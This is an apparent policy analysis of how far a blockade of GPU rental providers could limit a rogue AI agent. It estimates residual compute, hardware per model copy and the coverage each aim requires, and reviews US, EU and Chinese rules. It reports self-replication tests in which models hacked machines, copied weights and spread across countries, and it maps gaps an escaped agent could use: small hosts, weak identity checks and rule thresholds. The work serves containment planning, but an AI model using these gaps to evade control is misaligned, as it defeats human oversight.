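| Installed capacity outside the five | 0.9 million H100e, early 2024 | 5.8 million H100e, end of 2025 | How much could be left for an agent |

The largest firms' share matters most if the aim is to stop an agent from renting a very large cluster, for example to train a new model. In the model behind the table of firms, only nine providers have at least 100,000 H100e for rent, and about 50 have at least 10,000. If those 50 joined a blockade, an agent could not rent 10,000 H100e from any single provider, though it could still combine smaller rentals from many hosts. Combined rentals are much less useful for training, which needs fast connections between chips, than for running many separate copies of a finished model.

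Spending figures weakly support the earlier finding that this share has probably stopped rising. In the June quarter of 2026, the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment, 87% more than a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *Chart*, calculates that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers equalled 26.8% of that spending, down from a peak of 33.2% three quarters before. The hyperscalers could be buying a smaller share of the world's chips, but they may instead be spending more on chips they design themselves, buildings or expensive memory.

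The number of providers affects how hard a blockade is to organise and how quickly a fixed list of members goes out of date. SemiAnalysis added 114 firms to its list between November 2025 and September 2026. If they were as large, on average, as the firms SemiAnalysis had listed but not reviewed, they had about 440,000 H100e in total, a little over 2% of the rentable capacity that probably existed by September. A blockade that never updated its list would therefore lose about two percentage points of coverage in ten months, or less if some of the added firms were older ones that SemiAnalysis had only just found.

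Burch and Margulies (2026) describe a wave of tiny new neoclouds whose founders include the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer. Many may not last. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* discusses how many of these firms the market can support, given their debt. A shakeout would shorten the list of providers, but the bankrupt firms' chips would still exist. Coverage would improve if a large cloud bought them, but lenders could instead sell them in small lots, and they could end up with hosts that nobody has listed.

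If the aim is to deprive a small agent of every machine, the absolute amount of capacity outside the largest firms matters most, and that amount can grow even while its share falls. For example, if the world's stock of chips triples while the outside share falls from 37% to 29%, outside capacity grows to about 2.4 times its original size (3 × 29/37).

However, total capacity roughly triples in a year, and the outside share took seven quarters to fall that far. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold in seven quarters, which fits the roughly sixfold rise (about 2.9-fold a year) in outside capacity in the table.

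Growth has since slowed a little. Quarterly sales were roughly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, they would add 29 million during 2026. The world's stock would then reach about 49 million, 2.5 times its level a year earlier.

Another source suggests faster growth. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a world total of 44 million, compared with about 31 million at mid-year in the projection above. But Liang's list includes sites still under construction, so the implied total is too high if some of the 12 million H100e weren't yet running.

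If total capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, outside capacity will shrink only if its share falls from 29% to below 12%. Recent figures show no sign of a fall that large. If the share stays at 29%, outside capacity will grow from 5.8 million to about 14 million H100e by the end of 2026. Not all of this capacity is for rent, but the rentable part has probably grown too.

AI developers might absorb some of this capacity. In a simple scenario from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 40% after two and a half years. Everyone else's share falls from 80% to 60%, but because the total grows almost 16-fold, they still have nearly 12 times as much computing power as before.

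As rentable capacity grows, a blockade must cover a larger share of it to leave the same amount outside. At the end of 2025, covering 95% would have left 480,000 rentable H100e outside. If rentable capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, coverage would have to reach 98% by the end of 2026 and 99.2% by the end of 2027 to leave no more than that. If provider sizes follow the distribution in the table of firms, the number of participants would have to rise from about 55 to 140 and then to more than 230.

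## What is left under a partial blockade, and what a rogue AI agent needs

Even if a blockade cut off 95% of rentable capacity, the available chips outside it could run roughly 300 copies of one of the strongest downloadable models, and each copy could serve dozens of AI agents at once. A blockade therefore has almost no chance of completely preventing a rogue agent from running. It could limit how many agents run on the strongest models, but only if it covered a very large share of capacity. A more realistic aim is to keep the population of rogue agents far smaller than the population of AIs that everyone else is using.

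### The hardware for one copy

A model's weights usually have to fit in its GPUs' memory for it to run at a useful speed. Barnett puts the weights of the top downloadable models at around 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 could hold a model that size, though in practice it would take 16, or two full servers. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, which would barely be enough.

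The newest models are larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The largest Chinese models before it had 1.6 trillion, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

Moonshot AI released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)). It is the same size and should need about the same hardware. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In a ranking based on real people's sessions with AI agents, it came first among downloadable models but 13th overall. Both results are from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶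 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

Compression can't shrink these models much further without some loss of quality. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 TB. But *Kimi K3* explains that Moonshot AI trained the model to work with 4-bit weights, so the 1.56 TB download is already compressed.

The table shows how many chips one copy of Kimi K3 needs, according to *Kimi K3* in the instructions for SGLang, a popular program for running models.

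| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips per copy | Total memory | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB | 32 H100e |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB | 16 H100e |
| B200 | 180 GB | 16 | 2,880 GB | about 40 H100e |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB | about 20 H100e |

SGLang has fully tested only the B300 version, but other sources support most of the table. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a similar program, gives the same minimums for the B200 and B300 and says the model "can barely fit" on eight B300s. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists a working version on two H200 servers. The cloud firm Hyperstack ran the model on 32 of its H100s, which rent for $64 an hour in total, or about $47,000 a month. The model was ready eleven minutes after the software started.

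A rogue agent could manage with the minimum number of chips, but companies that serve many customers use more. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* describes setups with 16 to 48 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64.

### How many agents one copy can serve

One copy of a model can work for many agents at once, but each agent takes up memory. In 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, the stored data grows with every token (a word or part of a word) that the agent reads or writes. The dimensions SemiAnalysis lists imply about 25–28 kilobytes per token, or up to 2.8 GB for an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens. The other 69 layers together store a fixed 0.2–0.4 GB. SGLang may keep up to five versions of this fixed part to avoid repeating earlier work. In total, such an agent needs roughly 3–5 GB.

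Eight B300s have about 740 GB of memory left after loading the weights, and the software needs part of that. With SGLang's published settings, one of these servers can handle between 60 and 101 requests at once if each is about 9,000 tokens long. Agents with longer histories would lower that number, but the model can serve other agents while some wait for other programs to finish. The calculations below assume 80 agents per copy, both on eight B300s and on 32 H100s, which have slightly more total memory but are slower.

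A rogue population scattered across single servers would probably get less work out of each chip than a large AI company does. A single agent on eight of Nvidia's GB300s gets 111 tokens per second, or about 14 per GPU, according to vLLM. The total rises to 331 if a small helper model drafts text for the large one to check. On large clusters that serve many users, vLLM reports over 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, and SGLang reports about 3,000 in a test on 64 GPUs. A server working for 80 agents would close part of this gap.

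### Comparing need with residual capacity

Suppose 10 million H100e are rentable, which is close to the earlier estimate for the end of 2025. A blockade with 95% coverage leaves 500,000 of them. If 2% of those are available to a new customer, the agent can choose from 10,000. The table shows how many copies of different models those chips could run if they were all H100s.

| Coverage | Residual capacity, H100e | Free, H100e | Copies of a 1 TB model (16 H100s) | Copies of Kimi K3 (32 H100s) | Copies of Qwen3.5-122B (2 H100s) |
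|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 625 | 312 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 2,000 | 125 | 62 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 200 | 12 | 6 | 100 |

*Original calculation.*

If each copy of Kimi K3 runs 80 agents, the free chips could support about 25,000 agents at 95% coverage, 5,000 at 99% and 480 at 99.9%.

The assumption that 2% of capacity is free may be too low. Most of the residual capacity would belong to small hosts, and the earlier estimate of their free share was 2–20%. At 20%, the agent could run about ten times as many copies as the table shows. If it eventually took over all 500,000 H100e as other customers' contracts ended, it could run more than 15,000 copies of Kimi K3. Growth in rentable capacity during 2026 would more than double these numbers.

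However, many free chips are too scattered to run a large model. Kimi K3 needs four H100 servers with fast connections between them, so it can't run on a few free GPUs at each of ten hosts. The average owner on Vast.ai has about 20 GPUs, which is too few. The true number of Kimi K3 copies could therefore be much lower than the table shows. This hardly affects Qwen3.5-122B, which can run on two GPUs in one machine.

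The type of chip matters too, because H100e doesn't account for memory. An H200 counts as one H100e but has 76% more memory than an H100, so 10,000 H100e of H200s could hold 625 copies of Kimi K3, twice as many as the same number of H100s. B200s are much faster, so fewer of them make up 10,000 H100e. A server with eight B200s has 1,440 GB of memory, slightly too little for the weights, so each copy needs two servers and 10,000 H100e of B200s would hold only 250 copies. Even if the residual capacity in H100e were known exactly, an estimate of how many copies it can run could therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

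### What coverage each aim requires

A blockade could have three different aims: preventing any copy from running, keeping the number of rogue agents small, or keeping the rogue population far behind legitimate users. The coverage needed to keep the number of agents at or below *N* is:

coverage = 1 − *Nh* / (*afR*)

Here *h* is the computing power one copy needs, *a* is the number of agents per copy, *f* is the share of residual capacity the agent can get, and *R* is the total rentable capacity. For example, to allow no more than 1,000 agents on Kimi K3 when the agent can get 2% of the residual capacity, coverage must be 1 − (1,000 × 32) / (80 × 0.02 × 10,000,000), or 99.8%.

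| Aim | Coverage needed if the agent can get 2% of residual capacity | Coverage needed if it can get all of it |
|---|---|---|
| No copy of a model that runs on one H100 | over 99.9995% | over 99.99999% |
| No copy of Kimi K3 | over 99.98% | over 99.9996% |
| At most 1,000 agents on Kimi K3 | 99.8% | 99.996% |
| At most 10,000 agents on Kimi K3 | 98% | 99.96% |
| At most 100,000 agents on Kimi K3 | 80% | 99.6% |
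| At most 1% of the world's AI computing power | none | 98% |
| At most 5% of the world's AI computing power | none | 90% |

*Original calculation for 10 million rentable H100e and 20 million installed.*

A blockade can't prevent every copy from running. Unknown providers hold between 5% and 25% of rentable capacity, so organisers couldn't confirm even 99% coverage. Each provider that joined would also have to stop practically every forbidden rental, because a single missed rental is enough to let one copy run.

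A partial blockade can keep the number of agents small only if a number like 10,000 counts as small. Limiting the number to 10,000 agents on Kimi K3 requires 98% coverage, or about 140 firms by the earlier estimate, and the limit holds only while nearly all of the remaining chips are busy. If the agent can gradually take over those chips, the same limit requires 99.96% coverage.

Keeping a rogue population far behind legitimate users requires much less. At 90% coverage, which would take about 27 firms, an agent that rented every remaining chip would have 5% of the world's AI computing power. In a tight market it couldn't reach 1% at first, with or without a blockade, because so few chips are free. The blockade would stop the agent from accumulating more over time.

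Cost would probably limit it sooner. At October's average price for completed rentals, 500,000 H100s would cost about $1 billion a month, not much less than Anthropic pays SpaceX. An agent spending that much would be one of the largest customers in the market, and its suppliers would presumably want to know who it was. But cost would do little to limit small populations. At Hyperstack's price, a copy of Kimi K3 that serves 80 agents costs less than $600 per agent each month, and an agent that can do skilled work online might earn more than that.

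A rogue population's share of computing power is also an imperfect measure of how far behind it is. If the agent runs on weights stolen from a leading developer, it may have a better model than most legitimate users. A small population could then be more capable than its share of the chips suggests.

### What replication tests have found

The calculations above assume that a rogue agent can obtain any available chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave some reason to doubt this when it said in February that current models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing identity checks to get access to cloud computing.

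The tests behind that conclusion are now old. The report's chart of replication skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and GPT-4o, from 2024. Even these models scored highly on tasks related to obtaining computing power, though their results on other tasks were more mixed. In RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. But RepliBench tested each skill separately, so a high score didn't show that the model could complete the whole process.

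In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported tests of a longer process, in which a model had to break into another machine, copy a set of weights and the agent software onto it, and start a working copy there. The success rates below exclude runs where the model refused.

| Model | Released | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
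| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

Models that had no access to their own weights copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, while downloadable models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one A100, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In one run it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

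The targets were easy because the researchers set up each machine with one simple weakness and no other defences. Success rates against well-protected servers would be lower. The models didn't have to rent anything, so the tests give no direct evidence about identity checks.

The safety report's broader point, that models couldn't reliably complete the key steps of replication, is therefore out of date for the technical steps, at least against weak targets. There is no equally direct newer evidence on its statement about identity checks. But Claude's success rate on the technical steps rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so the newest models may fail identity checks less often than older ones did, and they won't face these checks at hosts that don't carry them out.

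The tests also point to a limit on any blockade, since an agent that can break into machines doesn't have to rent them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that a model running on a single GPU could keep a self-spreading program going in an isolated test network. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying until one worked. Hijacked machines add to the residual capacity in the table, and nobody has a good estimate of how many there could be.

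### Whether limiting scale is worth the effort

Barnett argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because controlling the hardware that runs a finished model may be prohibitively difficult. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. A model's weights are also easy to copy, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. To contain such a model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. If the model could also replicate and adapt on its own, Barnett thinks shutting it down could be extraordinarily difficult.

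*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar view from the perspective of companies that use agents. It says rogue replication "sits at the edge" of what controls on the use of agents can address, because no one has the authority to shut down all the copies.

The figures for Kimi K3 mostly support Barnett's argument. Between 8 and 32 GPUs is more than "a few", but eight B300s fit in one server, and even 99.9% coverage could leave enough free chips for several copies. However, Barnett asks whether governments could stop a dangerous model from being used at all, which is the most demanding of the three aims. A blockade that failed to do this could still limit the number of copies.

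The best argument for limiting scale is that many dangerous activities need a lot of computing power even after a model is trained. Models often do better on hard problems if they can work for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that limits on training are therefore not enough, and that governments also need ways to govern the running of finished models. Barnett partly agrees. He writes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of running time, running it that much may be feasible only on large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring.

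For example, a blockade with 90–98% coverage could make a real difference if rogue AI agents can do AI research. Barnett worries that a model with this ability could make rapid progress without any large training run. But 500 rogue agents would probably make much slower progress than 500,000, and legitimate developers would have far more computing power to work on defences.

The best downloadable models also need more hardware than they used to. An earlier Moonshot AI model, Kimi K2.6, runs on four B300s or eight H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Kimi K3 needs twice as many of either. If this continues, fewer small hosts will be able to run the strongest downloadable model.

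But the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling. In the replication tests, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy of itself. Its successor, which has the same number of parameters and ran on the same type of chip, succeeded 13% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single GPU, did as well as GPT-5.4 and much better than GPT-5, a leading model of the previous summer. The comparison favors the smaller model because the GPT models had to copy a larger set of weights, but the downward trend in hardware needs is clear. Even if a blockade keeps the newest models off small hosts this year, equally capable models might be able to run on those hosts next year.

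Some kinds of harm also don't depend on scale. One copy of a capable model might be enough to break into a hospital's computers or help someone design a weapon. In those cases Barnett's conclusion holds, because a blockade would have to stop every copy. A blockade would be more useful against plans that need tens of thousands of agents working for months, such as a large research effort or attacks on many companies at once. The agent would have to keep finding new chips, and each provider that closed one of the agent's accounts would set it back.

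## Which laws can make providers take part

As of early December 2026, no known law specifically requires GPU providers to refuse a rogue AI agent. The United States came closest in January 2024, when it proposed that cloud firms verify their foreign customers' identities, but that proposal never took effect. The main American rule in force restricts large rentals by Chinese companies. China requires internet companies to verify their customers' identities.

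Providers can already turn a customer away without a law. TensorDock's terms, for example, let it choose whom it serves. But agreeing with competitors to refuse a customer is riskier, because American antitrust law can treat this as an illegal boycott. A law requiring providers to refuse the customer would largely remove that risk and also bind providers that would rather make the sale.

### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

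The proposal grew out of two executive orders. Donald Trump issued the first in January 2021 and Joe Biden the second in October 2023, according to the National Law Review. Trump's order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. It required the Commerce Department to make providers verify foreign customers. Biden's order also covered foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

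The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, set out the details in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have bound every American provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out raw computing machines over the internet and includes GPU rental. It would also have covered American resellers and free trials.

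Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. For foreign customers, they would also have had to verify the identity of the account's owner and of any foreign "beneficial owner", an individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. Providers could have designed their own checks, but would have needed a procedure for customers who failed them, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely while repeating the checks. They would also have had to keep records for two years after an account closed, and to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it didn't carry out similar checks.

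Two other parts went beyond identity checks. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, though this wouldn't have caught an agent running a finished model. The Secretary of Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a whole country, if there was evidence of malicious use. This is the closest any American proposal has come to a compute blockade, but it would have been slow. The Secretary would first have had to investigate and consult at least six other senior officials, and the ban would have taken effect 30 days after publication. By comparison, one agent in the replication tests described earlier spread to three more countries in under three hours.

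The proposal had two other large gaps. Providers didn't have to verify American customers, so an agent with a plausible American identity could have avoided the check. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers were also exempt. American firms control about 83% of the world's rentable capacity by the earlier estimate, but if they ran all their foreign sites through subsidiaries, the rule would have reached only the roughly two-thirds located in the United States.

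### What the checks would have cost

The Bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure is so high because the Bureau counted every telecommunications reseller in the country, reasoning that any of them might also resell cloud services.

Its per-firm cost estimates are more informative. Checking a new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39. With updates and annual certification included, the Bureau's estimates add up to roughly $10,000 a year for a firm with 100 new foreign accounts and $82,000 for one with 1,000, plus about $11,000 to set up the system. The annual cost would therefore equal between half a month's and four months' rent on one eight-GPU H100 machine at October's advertised price.

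That is trivial for Amazon and bearable for most neoclouds, but it would be a bigger problem for a marketplace with many small customers. Vast.ai had more than 19,000 sign-ups in February 2026, and checking them all by hand at $39 each would have cost about $740,000. Because $39 is about what a customer pays to rent an A100 for a day, manual checks would also make the smallest rentals unprofitable. Vast.ai would surely use software instead, which is much cheaper but probably easier for an AI to fool.

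### Objections and fate

The industry had raised its main objections in 2021, when the Bureau asked for advice on how to carry out Trump's order and received 21 comments. Most commenters worried about cost. Some thought the rule would fail because malicious customers could get around identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, or that collecting their data might conflict with European and Californian privacy law.

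In response, the Bureau dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers, let providers choose their own methods, exempted foreign subsidiaries and offered exemptions to firms with good programmes against abuse. These concessions made the rule cheaper to comply with, but some also weakened it against an agent that could forge documents or rent abroad. Lawyers still considered the burden heavy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* described the customer checks as expansive and noted that the reporting duty could cover all sufficiently large models.

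The comment period ended in April 2024, and the Commerce Department apparently never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the parts on resellers and AI training. He didn't revoke his own 2021 order at that time, so a president could probably revive the basic identity checks without a new act of Congress, though the Bureau had expected to give firms up to a year to comply.

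### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to influence data centres through the chips they buy. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Few restrictions |
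| 2 | Most other countries, including India and the UAE | A cap for each country equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027 |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Almost no licences |

Approved data-centre operators could build beyond the caps. A company from a tier 1 country could apply for "universal" approval, which let it build in tier 2 without a licence for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Companies that didn't qualify could apply for approval in a particular country, which limited them to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. Both kinds of operator had to meet security requirements, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*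 dates to January 2026.

These limits would have helped a blockade indirectly, by keeping most large clouds' capacity in a few friendly countries. They would have done little about small hosts, because a company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, enough to run 53 copies of Kimi K3.

The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Industry and American allies had objected to the rule. The same day, the Bureau warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, and that they might need a licence to supply American chips for training AI models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence.

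The withdrawal left companies unsure which older controls still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters had needed licences for advanced chips since November 2023, even for their subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). It let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026), but did not define "bona fide". It did not order data centres to switch off any chips.

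### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau decided in 2009 that cloud computing wasn't an export, so Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. It reaffirmed that decision in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 mostly closes this gap for large rentals. The rule still regulates chips rather than rentals, so a company needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

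The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator must get a licence. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to comply or face restrictions on future chip exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Operators must check who ultimately owns their customers. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

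Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones.

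A rogue agent could run 23 copies of Kimi K3 below that threshold, enough for more than 1,800 agents by the earlier estimate. Even above the threshold, the rule would apply only if the agent was working for a company from one of the listed countries. The threshold suits the Bureau's purpose, which is to stop Chinese firms from training and running advanced models on a large scale.

The rule is more useful to a blockade as a model, because the Bureau could use a similar licence requirement to make foreign data centres refuse customers the United States names. The Bureau can also put pressure on governments that don't cooperate. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. A rule of this kind could reach the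 rentable capacity outside both the United States and China, which is about a fifth of the total.

The United States has tried to impose customer checks inside China. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to export some advanced chips there case by case, and buyers must vet their cloud customers and block remote access by anyone on American blacklists (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)). Enforcing this on a Chinese cloud would be difficult, and Beijing has kept out most of the chips it would cover. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered mainland China under these conditions, the customer checks would apply to hardware equal to about 6% of rentable capacity at the end of 2025.

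### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but there is no sign that the Senate has passed it. The act would give rules like the one from November a firmer legal basis and could make it easier to restrict a particular user.

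Bills that apply only to very large data centres would help less. One bill from the previous U.S. Congress defined a "covered data center" as a site that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. That would take about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, and hardly any small host would come close.

The AI Kill Switch Act sounds more relevant. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would require certain companies to be able to stop their AI systems and suspend users, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down its system. Defying such an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

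The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as a duty on developers. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is broader. It covers any company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or operates a product that includes one.
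- It makes that system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

A cloud firm can therefore qualify without having developed a model. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and would be covered if it earned enough from doing so. But a company that only rents out GPUs doesn't operate the customer's model or offer it to anyone, so CoreWeave's ordinary rentals and Vast.ai's marketplace would almost certainly be outside the bill. The department would have to update the definitions every year and might try to extend them to GPU rental, but that would go far beyond the current wording. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expected few companies to reach the $500 million threshold.

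If a model escaped, the department could order OpenAI to shut down the copies on OpenAI's own servers, but it couldn't use the same power to make an unrelated GPU provider close the account running a stolen copy. The bill would do even less about an agent running on Kimi K3, because anyone can download that model and the agent itself would be the operator of the rogue copy.

The definition of an incident is also narrower than the bill's origins suggest. It includes an AI gaining unauthorised access to its own weights or sabotaging a shutdown, but only outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach might not have counted, because it began during a test and involved an unreleased model. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who had just been elected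 to his party's House leadership, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### How quickly one government can stop one firm

The United States has already acted much faster than these bills and rules suggest it can. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the withdrawal came in the same month as an executive order that called for only a "voluntary framework" for testing new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

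The department can use export law quickly because it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. It did so in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China. The letters have to concern exports, which makes them awkward to use on an American cloud serving an account that appears to be American. But the department seems willing to interpret its powers broadly at short notice. According to Wiley Rein, it had traditionally held that letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export. Anthropic's customers use its models in much the same way.

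The Anthropic case was also easy in practice. The government knew which company to contact, and that company controlled every copy it was told to withdraw and had far too much to lose to ignore the order. A blockade with 95% coverage would require similar cooperation from about 55 firms, some of them abroad. The government would also have to tell them which accounts to close, because a provider usually can't see which model a customer is running. It could send 55 letters in a day, but finding the accounts would probably take longer.

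### Laws outside the United States

European Union law is stricter than American law on the security of cloud firms, but it doesn't require them to identify GPU customers the way the 2024 proposal would have. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires medium-sized and large cloud firms to manage security risks and to warn the authorities of serious incidents within 24 hours. It generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in revenue, which would exclude many small hosts. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, but like the Kill Switch Act, it gives no similar power over companies that only rent out the chips.

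The United Kingdom also has security rules for cloud firms and exempts small ones. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed to extend these rules to large data centres and to let ministers give orders to regulated firms when national security is at risk. This power could be a good basis for ordering providers to refuse service, because it doesn't depend on who the customer is.

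China's law is closest to what a blockade needs. Its Counter-Terrorism Law requires internet companies, among others, to check their customers' identities and to refuse service to anyone who won't identify themselves. The government also has broad powers to order companies to act during security emergencies. Alibaba or Tencent would probably close an account very quickly if Beijing told them to. But Beijing might not give that order for a blockade organised by the United States, and hosts with smuggled chips might not follow the identity rules.

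The Gulf states can often act through ownership. The UAE's government hardly needs a law to influence G42, because its national security adviser controls the firm. Saudi Arabia requires cloud providers to register with its communications regulator. In 2025 it published a draft law that would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law. If Saudi Arabia adopts it, a foreign government might be able to order those data centres to refuse customers without waiting for Saudi officials.

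The table compares the main measures. The last column gives the share of rentable capacity from providers that each measure could bind, including providers the agent might never approach.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status, early December 2026 | Rough reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 customer-check proposal | American clouds and their resellers | Identify foreign customers, report some AI training, refuse on order | Never in force | 67–83% |
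| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exporters and approved operators | Secure chips and limit where they go | Repealed, never enforced | About 20%, new chips only |
| January 2026 chip rule | Chinese buyers of licensed chips | Identify customers and refuse blacklisted ones | In force | Close to zero so far |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | Check ownership, get a licence or refuse large Chinese customers | In force | About 20% |
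| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that operate and sell very large models | Report incidents and shut down on order | In a House committee | No plain GPU rental |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large clouds | Report security incidents | In force | Perhaps 5% |
| China's Counter-Terrorism Law | Internet companies in China | Identify customers and refuse unidentified ones | In force | About 6–12% |

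*Reach is an original estimate from the capacity shares in earlier sections.*

### A customer that is not a person

Most of these measures depend on who the customer is or where it comes from. A rogue AI agent has no nationality, headquarters or parent company. In the 2024 proposal, a "person" is an individual or an entity, and the Secretary's power to ban accounts covers only foreign ones. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and rented GPUs in Texas, it would be hard to identify a foreign person for the Secretary to ban.

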